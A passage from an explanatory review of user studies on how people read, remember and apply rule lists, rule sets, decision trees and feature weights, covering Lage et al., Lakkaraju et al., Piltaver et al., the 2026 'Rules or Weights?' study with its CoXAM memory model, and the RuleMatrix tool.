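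These are opinions about how understandable the output seemed. Participants did not have to answer questions about a patient or the model, and a test might have produced a different ranking. The list for one patient gives her body mass index as 32.5 with a weight of 85%, but not whether this raises or lowers her risk, or at what value a rule would stop applying. The raw rules, which participants liked least, contain those thresholds, so they give a reader a better chance of finding out whether losing weight would change the prediction.

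Ratings also cannot reveal whether the weights are any good. Umbrico and colleagues borrowed their formula from search engines, which give a word a high score if it is frequent in one document but rare in the rest. They treated rules as documents and factors as words, then reversed the score so that factors occurring in many rules would rank highest. The published formula does not always do that. Suppose seven rules of equal length and coverage apply to a patient, and a factor occurs once in each of *s* rules. Before the reversal, its score is proportional to

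*s* × log(7 / *s*)

A lower value means a higher final weight. With natural logarithms, a factor that occurs in all seven rules scores 0 and correctly comes first. But a factor in one rule scores 1.95 and a factor in three rules scores 2.54, so the formula gives the rarer factor more weight. Participants could find such a list clear and still misjudge which factors occur most often in the model's rules.

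## How the number, length and wording of rules affect readers

An algorithm that learns rules can simplify them in several ways, each of which may reduce accuracy. In their 2016 method, Lakkaraju and colleagues give a rule set a higher score for predicting well and for having few rules, short rules and little overlap between rules. The weight on each kind of simplicity determines how much accuracy the algorithm will give up for it. They chose the weights that gave the best predictions within fixed limits, such as a maximum of 15 rules. A designer who wanted to choose weights to help readers would need to know which kind of complexity slows people down most.

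### An experiment with 900 people and invented aliens

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much readers are hindered by three kinds of complexity in a rule set: its size, the number of intermediate concepts, and how often the relevant conditions recur. An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions used as a unit, such as "over 60 with high blood pressure". They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran six experiments with 150 people each, one for each kind of complexity in each of two domains.

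Both domains were about aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In the recipe domain, the rules stated which foods an alien would accept in various settings. In the clinical domain, they stated which drugs would treat its symptoms. The logic was the same in both. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, includes a line meaning that if the alien is calm, or nodding while it is sunny, it will accept spices, or vegetables with grains. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains, vegetables and so on.

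Participants did three tasks. In forward simulation, they chose a food or drug that the rules recommended. In verification, they judged whether a given recommendation followed the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether that answer would change if one observation about the alien changed. Everyone did all three tasks at every level of complexity in their experiment, so differences between people have little effect on comparisons within an experiment.

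Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed only people who got all three questions right in one of two practice rounds, and dropped six more who took over five minutes on a single question. That left 367 people, or 41% of participants. Some of those excluded were probably rushing to collect their $3, but the researchers also think the tasks were hard for laypeople. The results therefore describe people who could handle this kind of logic after a short tutorial, and complexity may hinder other readers more.

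### New concepts took the most time

The researchers estimated how many seconds each extra line, term, concept or repetition added to the time readers took to answer correctly. "Outcome terms" are the foods or drug classes listed after "then". The researchers lengthened these lists because readers can skim a condition for the relevant word but have to read the whole outcome.

| What increased | Levels tested | Seconds per step (clinical, recipe) | Seconds from lowest to highest level | Change in difficulty rating (1–5) |
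|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 2, 5, 10 | 1.2, 1.0 | 8 to 9 | +0.4 |
| Outcome terms | 2, 5 | 2.4, 1.6 | 5 to 7 | +0.3 |
| Intermediate concepts | 1, 3, 5 | 6.0, 5.9 | 24 | +0.7 to +1.0 |
| Repetitions | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.9, 0.9 | 3 to 6 | +0.2 |

The last two columns show the published estimates multiplied by the number of steps in the range. New concepts slowed readers most, followed by size and then repetition, and the difficulty ratings follow the same order. A 24-second delay is substantial, since a whole session, with a tutorial and up to 18 questions, averaged about 19 minutes.

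None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They suspect that people trying to be accurate spent longer on the hard versions. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower, because people guessed as the time ran out.

The paper's text reports the significant effects of size on response time in the recipe domain, but its results table reports them in the clinical domain. Several other results have the same mismatch, so the domain labels are probably swapped in either the text or the table. All the response-time estimates go in the same direction in both domains, so the ranking is the same whichever version is right.

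The ranking does depend on what the researchers asked people to do with each kind of complexity. To answer their questions, readers had to work out every intermediate concept. In the experiment on size, each observation about the alien appeared three times however many lines there were, so a longer set had more text to search but no more mentions of the conditions that mattered. The effects of concepts and lines therefore differed partly because readers had to work out every concept but could skim the extra lines.

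The evidence that repeating a variable adds little time is also weaker than it looks. Estimated from the published p-values, the 95% confidence interval for the time added by one more repetition runs from about −1.5 to 3.2 seconds in the recipe domain and from −1.3 to 5.1 seconds in the clinical domain. The upper end of the clinical interval is close to the time added by a new concept. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the 100 participants in an earlier experiment by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) were slower and less satisfied when variables recurred, as well as when explanations were larger or had more concepts.

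Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry less about overlapping rules and more about length and new concepts. But rules can repeat a condition without overlapping. For example, a rule for smokers over 50 and a rule for smokers aged 50 or under both mention smoking, but they never apply to the same person. Rules that do overlap can give conflicting predictions, which is still a good reason to avoid them even if repeated words slow readers down only a little.

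### What naming a concept does to the reader's work

Lage and colleagues also varied whether each intermediate concept had a name. These two invented versions of a clinic's policy have the same meaning:

```
Named:     "Vulnerable" means age > 60 and blood pressure = High
           If vulnerable and smoker = Yes, then refer
           If vulnerable and diabetes = Yes, then refer

Implicit:  If age > 60 and blood pressure = High and smoker = Yes, then refer
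           If age > 60 and blood pressure = High and diabetes = Yes, then refer
```

People were slower with named concepts, by 13 seconds in the clinical domain and 8 seconds in the recipe domain. The researchers had expected names to help, because a reader could work out once whether a patient is vulnerable and then reuse the answer.

A simple count suggests why. If a concept has *k* conditions and occurs in *u* rules, then the reader faces

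conditions if it is implicit: *k* × *u*

conditions and names if it is named: *k* + *u*

In the experiment, each named concept occurred twice outside its definition (*u* = 2). Naming a concept of two conditions therefore saves nothing (4 items either way), and naming one of three conditions saves one item (5 instead of 6). The reader also has to find the definition, work it out, remember the result and go back to the rules. With an implicit concept, everything needed to check a rule is on one line.

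If a concept made up of four conditions appears in ten rules, naming it reduces the number of terms from 40 to 14 (four in the definition and ten uses of the name), so naming would probably help. A familiar name could also help, because a doctor does not have to look up "hypertension". Lage and colleagues suggest testing both possibilities. They also cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster at simulating a program.

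Naming intermediate concepts can make a rule set much shorter when the concepts build on one another. For example, a model that predicts "yes" if an even number of its five yes-or-no features are present needs 16 rules of five predicates each as a flat rule set. It needs only 8 rules of two predicates each if the designer first defines whether an even number of the last two features are present, then of the last three, then of the last four. With ten features, the flat version needs 512 rules and the version with named concepts needs 18. Evidence from a four-line rule set therefore doesn't show that models should never name their concepts.

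### Why a rule list makes readers negate earlier rules

A rule list has hidden conditions of a different kind. The first three rules of a list that Lakkaraju and colleagues learned from medical records are, slightly reworded:

```
If smoker = Yes and respiratory illness = Yes and age ≥ 50, then lung cancer
else if risk of depression = Yes, then depression
else if age ≥ 60 and BMI ≥ 0.2, then diabetes
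```

BMI, or body mass index, is on the dataset's own scale here. The third rule has two predicates, but it applies only to people whom the first two rules missed. Ruling out the second is easy, because it means that the person has no risk of depression. Ruling out the first is harder. Its three predicates are joined by "and", so it fails if any one of them fails. The person must be a non-smoker, or have no respiratory illness, or be under 50. The last option drops out because the third rule requires an age of at least 60. Written so that it can stand alone, the third rule becomes two:

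```
If age ≥ 60 and BMI ≥ 0.2 and risk of depression = No and smoker = No,
   then diabetes
If age ≥ 60 and BMI ≥ 0.2 and risk of depression = No
   and respiratory illness = No, then diabetes
```

Someone who only wants a prediction for one patient can avoid negating rules by reading from the top and stopping at the first match. But anyone who wants to know which patients the model classifies as diabetic has to negate the earlier rules, and each line adds another rule to negate.

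In the user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people with a rule set were 17% more accurate and 22% faster than people with a rule list on multiple-choice questions about where the model's predictions change. When participants had to describe an outcome in their own words, the rule-set group was three times as accurate, used 74% fewer words and took 71% less time. Both groups tended to write down a series of unconnected conditions, which is a correct way to describe a rule set but leaves out the "else" that connects the rules in a list.

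This explanation of the error is convincing, but the percentages also reflect the different rules in the set and the list, which came from different algorithms. Rule sets can also produce ties, where one case matches rules that give different answers. In the published set from the same medical records, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.3 matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes, while the list gives a single answer, lung cancer.

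Lakkaraju and colleagues count the predicates of all earlier rules towards the length of a rule in a list, so the third rule above has a length of six. This is a sensible measure of the reader's work, but their average length of 8.6 for a list of 32 rules cannot have been calculated this way. Even if every rule had only one predicate, the lengths would run from 1 to 32 and average 16.5. Their claim that rule sets have rules up to 63% shorter is unreliable because it depends on that 8.6 figure.

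Evidence suggests that people find negation hard. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked people whether a decision tree agreed with various statements. Negated statements took longer to check, seemed more difficult and led to more mistakes. Negation had a larger effect than any change in the tree's size or shape. The negation was in the statements rather than the tree, but reading a rule list requires similar reasoning.

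### Tree size matters less than how far the reader has to go

The survey by Piltaver and colleagues had 98 questions about 11 decision trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. Of the 69 researchers, staff and students in computing who started it, 52 finished. The trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves (the final answers at the ends of the branches).

The researchers varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each question and what they call question depth, which is how far down the reader must go to find the answer. In the clinic's stroke-risk tree, a question about a patient with a prior stroke has a depth of 1, because the first branch gives the answer. A question about a 65-year-old with high blood pressure and no prior stroke has a depth of 3.

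Question depth had the largest effect. When people classified an animal, greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but only on non-trivial questions. Tree size had a larger effect when people had to discover something unusual about a class of animals, which meant searching much of the tree.

Experts in data mining answered 89% of those discovery questions correctly and students 64%, although both groups did well when they only had to classify an animal. A large tree may therefore cause much more difficulty for a reader who has never used one.

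When respondents rated whole decision trees without having to answer a question, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. Of those who compared a nine-leaf tree with two branches per question to a similar one with three, 42% saw little or no difference, and the rest split evenly between strong preferences for one or the other. The ratings come from only 11 trees, none of which people found difficult on average, so the number of leaves may not predict ratings as well for large trees.

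A count of leaves ignores where the common cases end up. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measures that give each leaf its own weight. With the share of cases that reach each leaf as its weight, the simplest version is the average depth:

average depth = sum over all leaves of (share of cases × depth of leaf)

The clinic's tree has leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. Suppose 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of patients reach them, respectively. The average patient then answers 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.7 questions. If a tree of the same shape had its most common cases at the bottom, with shares of 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%, the average would be 2.7. The second tree requires about 60% more questions on average, even though both trees have the same number of leaves.

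Their more elaborate measure also counts the branches at each step. With leaves weighted by their share of cases, its correlation with the ratings was 0.94, slightly lower than that of the plain leaf count. But people rated the whole tree at a glance, which is a poor test of a measure designed for typical use. For a tree that people use every day, putting common cases near the top probably helps more than removing a leaf or two.

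*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared rules with numerical feature weights and found no significant effect of complexity, which the researchers left out of their main analysis. An effect that depends on how much of the model people need to answer a question could easily disappear in a test where they need only a small part of it.

### Choosing a tree by predicting how well people will understand it

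A designer can collect data on which decision trees people understand and train a model on that data, rather than rely on one formula. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) did this in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* for trees that teach people to classify cases themselves. In their first experiments, people learned to recognise patients who needed further tests for suspected cancer. A tree with more rules contains more knowledge but can also overload the learner.

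The researchers found that how well people understood a decision tree correlated with the tree's characteristics. They trained a machine-learning model to predict this understanding and used it to select the most suitable tree. In new experiments with data on Crohn's disease, an inflammatory disease of the gut, they found significant improvements in both understanding and classification. Testing the method on a second disease is important because a model fitted to one set of trees might have learned patterns specific to those trees.

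The most accurate tree is not necessarily the best one to teach. Suppose a tree is right for 90% of patients, but people apply it correctly only 80% of the time. If there are two possible outcomes and the two kinds of error are independent, people end up with the right answer in

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases

The second term covers cases where a human mistake happens to cancel out the tree's. A simpler tree that is right for 85% of patients, and that people apply correctly 95% of the time, gives

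0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5% of cases

The simpler tree works better in practice, even though it looks worse in theory. The number of leaves is a sensible benchmark for methods like that of Cohen Arbiv and colleagues, because it is easy to compute and did very well in the ratings that Piltaver and colleagues collected.

### Longer rules can be more plausible

People can apply a rule without believing it. In crowdsourcing experiments published in 2020, participants from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada saw pairs of rules with the same outcome and rated which was more plausible, on a scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. One rule in each pair was usually longer. The two applied to about the same number of cases and were usually about equally accurate, but participants did not see those figures.

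The rules concerned edible and poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, deaths in traffic accidents and ratings of films. The correlation between length and plausibility can run from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people preferred longer rules:

| Domain | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation | After a check on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
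| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | |

Only the first two correlations in the fourth column differ significantly from zero. People had a weak to moderate preference for longer rules in two domains and did not prefer shorter rules in any. The largest effect comes from only ten pairs of rules, so it may partly reflect those particular rules. The analysis also treated every judgment as independent, although the same person often made several, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

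Earlier studies also found that people who knew the subject sometimes preferred longer rules or larger models. Kononenko (1993) reported that doctors rejected some automatically learned rules as too short. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that students considered larger models about employment contracts more understandable, but preferred smaller models about contact lenses, a subject they probably knew less about.

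People sometimes prefer shorter explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of why a computer had scheduled meetings at certain times. They favoured explanations that cited two people's preferences over those that cited three, and the tendency was much stronger when the alternative cited four. But those explanations justified a single decision already made, whereas a rule about mushrooms is a general claim, and readers may want more evidence before they accept it.

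### Biases that could make a long rule convincing

One proposed explanation is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second option, although it cannot be the more likely one, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. A long rule may likewise seem more likely to be correct because it gives a fuller description of a poisonous mushroom.

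The comparison is imperfect, though. The extra detail about Linda is part of the claim itself, where it can only lower the probability. An extra predicate in a rule is part of the condition. If *A* and *B* are predicates, then

P(*A* and *B*) is never higher than P(*A*)

but P(poisonous, given *A* and *B*) can be higher than P(poisonous, given *A*)

A second suspicious feature can be a good reason to think a mushroom is poisonous. Participants did not know how accurate either rule was, so it was reasonable for them to guess that the more specific one was safer.

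People may also have preferred longer rules because they misunderstood "and". In everyday English, "discounts for students and pensioners" covers anyone in either group. Someone who reads a rule that way will think that each extra predicate makes it apply to more cases, when it applies to fewer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a quiz in which people had to notice that some conditions could not be true at the same time. The preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of life but remained for mushrooms. The harder quiz also excluded far more people, with the failure rate for mushrooms rising from 13% to 44%. So the preference may have weakened because people understood "and" correctly, or because those who passed differed in other ways.

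Readers may also pay too little attention to sample size. A rule that was right in 95 of the 100 cases it covered has much stronger evidence behind it than one that was right in all three of its cases, though the second would impress most people. In another experiment, participants saw both how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. How often the rule was right affected their judgments, but the number of films had no detectable effect. Longer rules tend to fit the data more exactly and cover fewer cases, so readers who neglect sample size would favour them.

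Other biases could make a longer rule either more or less convincing. People tend to give more weight to things they recognise, and a longer rule has more chances to include something familiar, but also something strange. An attempt to measure this effect, based on how well connected each item was among Wikipedia articles, found no significant relationship. In mock legal cases, weak evidence of guilt can make people less inclined to believe that someone is guilty. An unconvincing extra predicate might make a rule less convincing in the same way.

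Relevance had a clearer effect than recognition. People generally found a rule more plausible if they considered its conditions relevant to the outcome, and the most relevant condition mattered more than their average relevance. This helps explain why length has no consistent effect. A longer rule has more chances to include a persuasive condition, but a short rule that already has one can be plausible without more.

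### Easy to apply, hard to believe

Two rules from the mushroom data are almost equally good by the usual measures. The first classifies mushrooms with a foul smell as poisonous and applies to 2,160 mushrooms in the dataset. The second has five conditions, about the veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk surface, and applies to 2,192. Both are correct for every mushroom they apply to. A reader can use the first rule just by smelling the mushroom, while the second requires five checks and some knowledge of mushrooms.

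In this case, the short rule is probably also easy to believe, because people already associate foul smells with danger. But a short rule can still be baffling. A program that looked for patterns in cities' quality of life found that cities where musicians had recorded many albums tended to score well. That rule is easy to apply, but it gives little idea of why those cities are pleasant to live in.

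Comments were similarly split in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions. Twelve participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, and 12 said the rules were hard to understand because they came without any reasoning. One participant found it harder to choose when some rules contained more information than others.

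Extra conditions can make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate. A designer who judged rules only by how plausible people found them could therefore add familiar, relevant-sounding conditions that just slow readers down. The designer could instead keep the rule short and put the additional evidence beside it, as Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) did with "supporting factors", which are features that differ strongly between the outcomes but are not in the rule. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors, and readers who only need the prediction can ignore them.

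## Applying rules from memory and finding what would change a prediction

In most of the experiments so far, participants could look at the rules while they answered. People who work with a model may also need to remember its rules, or to work out what would change a prediction. *Rules or Weights?* (March 2026) tested both abilities with decision-tree rules and with numerical feature weights.

The researchers trained two small neural networks. One classified wines as low or high quality from chemical measurements and was right for 85% of test wines. The other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous from physical features and was right for 78%. Each network had two surrogate models, a decision tree and a set of weights. Participants saw the outcomes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that a word like "poisonous" would not influence them.

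To use the weights, a reader multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds the results to a fixed starting number. A positive total means Type 2 and a negative one means Type 1. Suppose the weights are +40 for alcohol and −500 for vinegar taint (acetic acid), and the starting number is −200. A wine with 12% alcohol and a vinegar taint of 0.4 gets 480 − 200 − 200 = 80, so the prediction is Type 2.

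### How people follow a tree and try to change its answer

In the first study, 24 students thought aloud while they used both kinds of explanation. They predicted the network's output for some cases (forward simulation) and tried to change its output for others (a counterfactual task), doing each case first without the explanation and then with it. Because the experimenters partly guided the students, the study describes their methods of reasoning and not their success rates.

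This invented tree resembles the ones they saw:

```
Alcohol above 11?
  Yes: Sulphates above 0.5?
         Yes: Type 2
         No:  Type 1
  No:  Vinegar taint above 0.4?
         Yes: Type 1
         No:  Type 2
```

Students started at the root, the question at the top of the tree, and compared the wine's alcohol with the threshold. They did the same with each feature that followed until they reached the end. When the tree was hidden, they tried to follow the same path from memory. One student sometimes could not recall which feature came next, and another compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72.

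When using weights, some students did rough arithmetic and skipped the features that made little difference. Others ignored the numbers, looked at bars showing whether each value was high or low, and remembered only whether a feature counted towards Type 1 or Type 2.

In the counterfactual task, students had to change one feature as little as possible to switch the network's prediction. With a tree, they usually moved a value across the root threshold or the last threshold on the path. Take a wine with 13% alcohol, sulphates of 0.77 and a vinegar taint of 0.3, which the tree above classifies as Type 2. Lowering the sulphates below 0.5 makes it Type 1. Lowering the alcohol below 11% moves the wine to the other half of the tree, where its low vinegar taint also makes it Type 2.

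The root threshold is therefore easy to remember but not always useful for finding what would change a prediction. Crossing the last threshold changes the prediction if the other branch ends in the opposite outcome. In the study's trees, the other branch usually did, but it occasionally led to another question.

Some students repeated a change they had made earlier, such as raising the alcohol. This takes almost no thought, but it fails whenever the new prediction depends on a different feature. A wine with 13% alcohol and sulphates of 0.4 is Type 1 because of its sulphates, so raising its alcohol will not change the prediction.

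While the weights were visible, students could calculate exactly how much a feature had to change to alter the prediction. For example, the wine with a total of 80 needs slightly more than 80 / 40 = 2 percentage points less alcohol to become Type 1. When they worked from memory, they instead picked a feature they considered influential and adjusted it until they thought the prediction would change.

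### Why a path through a tree is easy to lose

To explain such mistakes, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person using these explanations. Its memory follows ACT-R, an established psychological theory. Each remembered fact is a small record, such as "first question, alcohol, threshold 11", and has a level of activation:

activation = ln(sum over past uses of 1/√*t*) − *m* + random noise

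Here *t* is the time since each use, and *m* is the number of details in the record that do not match what the person is trying to recall. The person retrieves the record with the highest activation if that activation is above a minimum level. Otherwise, recall fails.

Suppose someone used the root threshold 1, 4 and 16 minutes ago. Ignoring the noise, its activation is ln(1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 0.56. A threshold further down the tree that they used only once, 16 minutes ago, has an activation of ln(1/4) = −1.39. If the minimum level for recall is −1, they remember the root threshold but not the deeper one. Deeper thresholds are generally harder to remember, because every case passes through the root but only some cases reach any given question below it.

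People can also retrieve the wrong record. One student described a tree that tested alcohol twice, first against 11 and later against 9.8. Suppose the person in the example needs to remember 9.8, and the record for it has an activation of −1.39. The record for 11 has the right feature but the wrong position in the tree, so its activation drops by one point, from 0.56 to −0.44. That is still the highest activation and above the minimum, so the person remembers 11 and compares the wine with the wrong number.

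For every question on the path, a reader has to recall the feature, the threshold and where the chosen branch leads. At the end, they also need the outcome. A path with *d* questions therefore requires

facts to recall = 3*d* + 1

or 7 facts for two questions and 10 for three. If each fact has a 95% chance of being remembered, independently of the others, the reader completes the whole path 70% of the time with two questions and 60% with three.

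Applying a set of weights from memory requires remembering only one number per feature, and forgetting one may not matter. In the wine example, someone who forgot the weight for vinegar taint would get a score of 280 instead of 80, which is still positive. If they forgot a threshold in a decision tree, they would have to guess which branch to take.

### Accuracy with the explanation visible and hidden

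The main study had 340 online participants, after the researchers excluded another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Participants saw trees, weights or a random mixture of the two. Each made 40 predictions and then tried to change the prediction in 40 other cases, with the explanation visible for some cases and hidden for the rest. The paper reports 27,600 trials, although 80 trials for each of 340 people would be 27,200.

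After each prediction, participants learned the network's answer. The researchers chose cases for which each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a person who applied the explanation perfectly would score 90%. Guessing would give 50%. These were the main results for forward simulation:

| Data | Explanation | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Tree | 78.7% | 63.9% |
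| Mushrooms | Weights | 65.6% | not significantly different |
| Wine | Tree | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine | Weights | not significantly different | 72.3% |

Hiding the mushroom tree cut people's advantage over guessing by about half, from 28.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Hiding the wine tree had a similar effect, so there is good evidence that people find a tree harder to recall than to read.

The researchers also conclude that people can internalise weights more easily. This is less certain, because scores would also stay the same if people made little use of the weights even when they could see them. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a related study of 20 students, found that some became confused by an explanation of feature importance and went back to judging from the feature values alone. In the main study, participants who could see the mushroom weights did barely better than people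 working without their tree, which suggests that the weights did not help much.

Participants could also learn from the network's answers, and no group worked without explanations throughout, so it is unclear how much of the 63.9% and 72.3% scores with hidden explanations came from remembering those explanations. People can also predict well without knowing the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, some participants who predicted an AI's decisions accurately described its rule incorrectly.

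People who saw a mixture of trees and weights did about equally well with and without them. CoXAM's simulations suggest that they mostly relied on the tree, even for wine, where judging by the rough direction of each feature's effect would have been slightly more accurate. Following the tree took an estimated 9.1 seconds per case, compared with 11.1 for judging by direction.

CoXAM closely reproduced the average forward-simulation scores, with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility. But the researchers had fitted it to the same participants, so some agreement was expected. For the mushroom tree, a much simpler simulation that follows the tree and makes random mistakes did slightly better after a penalty for the number of adjustable settings. The memory account plausibly explains why people lose track of where they are in a hidden tree, but these results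 do not confirm it.

### Why the tree helped more with mushrooms

With the explanation visible, people predicted the mushroom network's output 13 points more accurately with a tree than with weights. The researchers think this is partly because the mushroom data are less linear. A weight represents a feature as always having the same effect. If mushrooms with stems of 5 to 10 cm were poisonous and shorter and taller ones were edible, no single weight for stem height could represent this, but a tree could with two thresholds.

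This cannot be the whole explanation, though. Because of how the researchers chose the cases, exact calculation with the weights would have matched the mushroom network 90% of the time, but people had trouble applying the weights.

The simulations suggest that their shortcuts worked less well on mushrooms. Judging by the rough direction of each feature was 73.3% accurate for wine but only 52.8% accurate for mushrooms, little better than guessing. This may be because a general impression such as "wide means Type 1" is unreliable when a feature's effect varies. Mental arithmetic was more accurate for mushrooms, at 62.7%, but only 48.1% accurate for wine, where the numbers were larger and harder to add.

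The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. That probably made little difference, since the researchers found no significant difference between trees with two and three levels of questions. But they tested only two datasets, and these differ in more than linearity, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule about when to use trees.

### Changing the tree's answer but not the network's

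People found it much harder to change a prediction than to make one. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. On the mushroom data, the type of explanation made no significant difference. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for forward simulation, where a guess is right half the time. To change a prediction, participants had to choose a feature, a direction and an amount, and they received no feedback.

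The poor result for the wine tree seems to have had little to do with forgetting. CoXAM estimated how often moving a value across a threshold would change the network's answer and how often it would change the tree's:

| Data | Tree | Changed the network's answer | Changed the tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Visible | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Mushrooms | Hidden | 45.1% | 68.3% |
| Wine | Visible | 33.2% | 61.3% |
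| Wine | Hidden | 29.3% | 53.8% |

Hiding the tree reduced success with the network by only about 4 points, probably because people had already used it for 40 predictions. The larger problem was that many changes that worked on the wine tree failed on the network.

The instruction to change a feature as little as possible made this more likely. Suppose the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11%, but the network's prediction for a particular wine changes at 11.6%. The two agree about the wine at 9% alcohol and at 13%. If a participant raises the alcohol from 10.5% to 11.1%, only the tree's prediction changes. A surrogate that agrees with a model on 90% of ordinary cases can therefore still be unreliable for finding what would change the model's predictions.

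People shown trees made smaller changes than people shown weights, probably because they were aiming for an exact threshold. Larger changes succeeded more often in the simulations. Exact thresholds are normally an advantage of rules, but here they led people to stop too soon. This would not happen if the tree were itself the model, and it could not happen in the counterfactual tasks of Lage and colleagues, where participants reasoned about the rules themselves.

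CoXAM also estimated that people given decision trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. Repeating a change altered the network's prediction only 21% to 33% of the time, depending on the data and whether the explanation was visible. Software could discourage this by showing the new prediction after each change.

### What this means for rules that stay on screen

In the 2021 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, alignment saved time while the rules stayed on screen. It may not also help people remember the rules, since accuracy fell in the 2026 study when participants could no longer see the trees. Designers who want people to apply rules from memory need to test the rules that way.

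The 2026 study cannot show whether alignment helps or hurts memory, because it did not vary the layout of the trees. CoXAM doesn't account for layout either, because its memory contains features, thresholds and branches but not their positions on the screen. Alignment might help if people remember the position of a filled cell in a column. It might also hurt, because a reader who finds the right predicate immediately gets less practice with the others than someone who has to search the whole list.

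Forgetting one of 18 independent rules in a rule set causes trouble only with the cases that rule covers, whereas forgetting the root threshold of a tree may lead to errors on any case. But the rule set has many more predicates to remember. The researchers say that CoXAM could handle rule sets and rule lists if they were converted to a common logical form, but that this would ignore differences in how hard each format is to read.

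### Earlier comparisons of rules and weights

*Rules or Weights?* also reviews earlier comparisons, which reached conflicting conclusions. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their anchors with LIME, a method that gives each feature a weight for one prediction. Their 26 participants, all students with some training in machine learning, predicted a model's output for new cases and could answer "I don't know". On income data, the results after seeing one explanation were:

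| Explanation | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
| LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |

Anchors were clearly better at preventing mistakes. But with LIME, people answered about 61% of all cases correctly (0.892 × 0.683) and about 28% incorrectly. With anchors, they answered 43% correctly. Which explanation is better depends on whether a wrong prediction is worse than none.

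*Evaluating Explainable AI* required an answer for every case and got a different result. On tabular data, LIME improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while anchors improved it by 5.0 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that LIME is better, because the difference of about 6 points has a margin of error of roughly 12. On counterfactual questions, the two methods produced almost identical gains.

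In the largest of these comparisons, people did better with rules. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, analysed answers from 930 people who applied a decision tree and a logistic regression, a model based on weights. They were right 77% of the time with the tree and 64% with the regression. When one input changed slightly, the figures were 77% and 62%. The regression required them to multiply, add and put the total into a formula, so their lower scores with it partly reflect the difficulty of arithmetic.

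Seeing a model's weights may help people learn how to change its predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a model less confident that they were genuine or fake. After training, when the weights were hidden, people who had seen them during training reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for people who had never seen them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero, and no group in the experiment was shown rules.

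Some of the disagreement may be due to whether people could see the explanation while answering. Slack and colleagues left the models on screen, and participants did best with the tree. In the forward-simulation part of *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the explanations were hidden during the test, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The gain was 5.7 points with LIME and 0.9 with anchors, which is consistent with the 2026 finding that hiding the explanation hurts performance more with rules than with weights. Neither gain was statistically significant, so a larger study is needed to test the pattern.

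## Aligned rule displays in tools for inspecting models

Tools for inspecting models keep the rules on screen, so users don't have to remember them. But a complex model can produce thousands of rules, far more than the 18 that people read in the 2021 experiment. Designers have therefore looked for ways to fit a large model on a screen while giving each feature a fixed position. The main example is SuRE, which Yuan and colleagues built in 2022, but the idea of an aligned display for inspecting models is older.

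### A histogram in every cell

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents a tool of the same name for people, such as doctors, who work with a model but know little about machine learning. The tool trains a surrogate rule list to imitate the model, then draws the list as a matrix with a row for each rule and a column for each feature.

Each filled cell contains a small histogram of the feature's values in the data. A grey box marks the range that the predicate allows, so the reader can see roughly how many cases fall inside it. The exact limits appear as text when the reader points at the cell.

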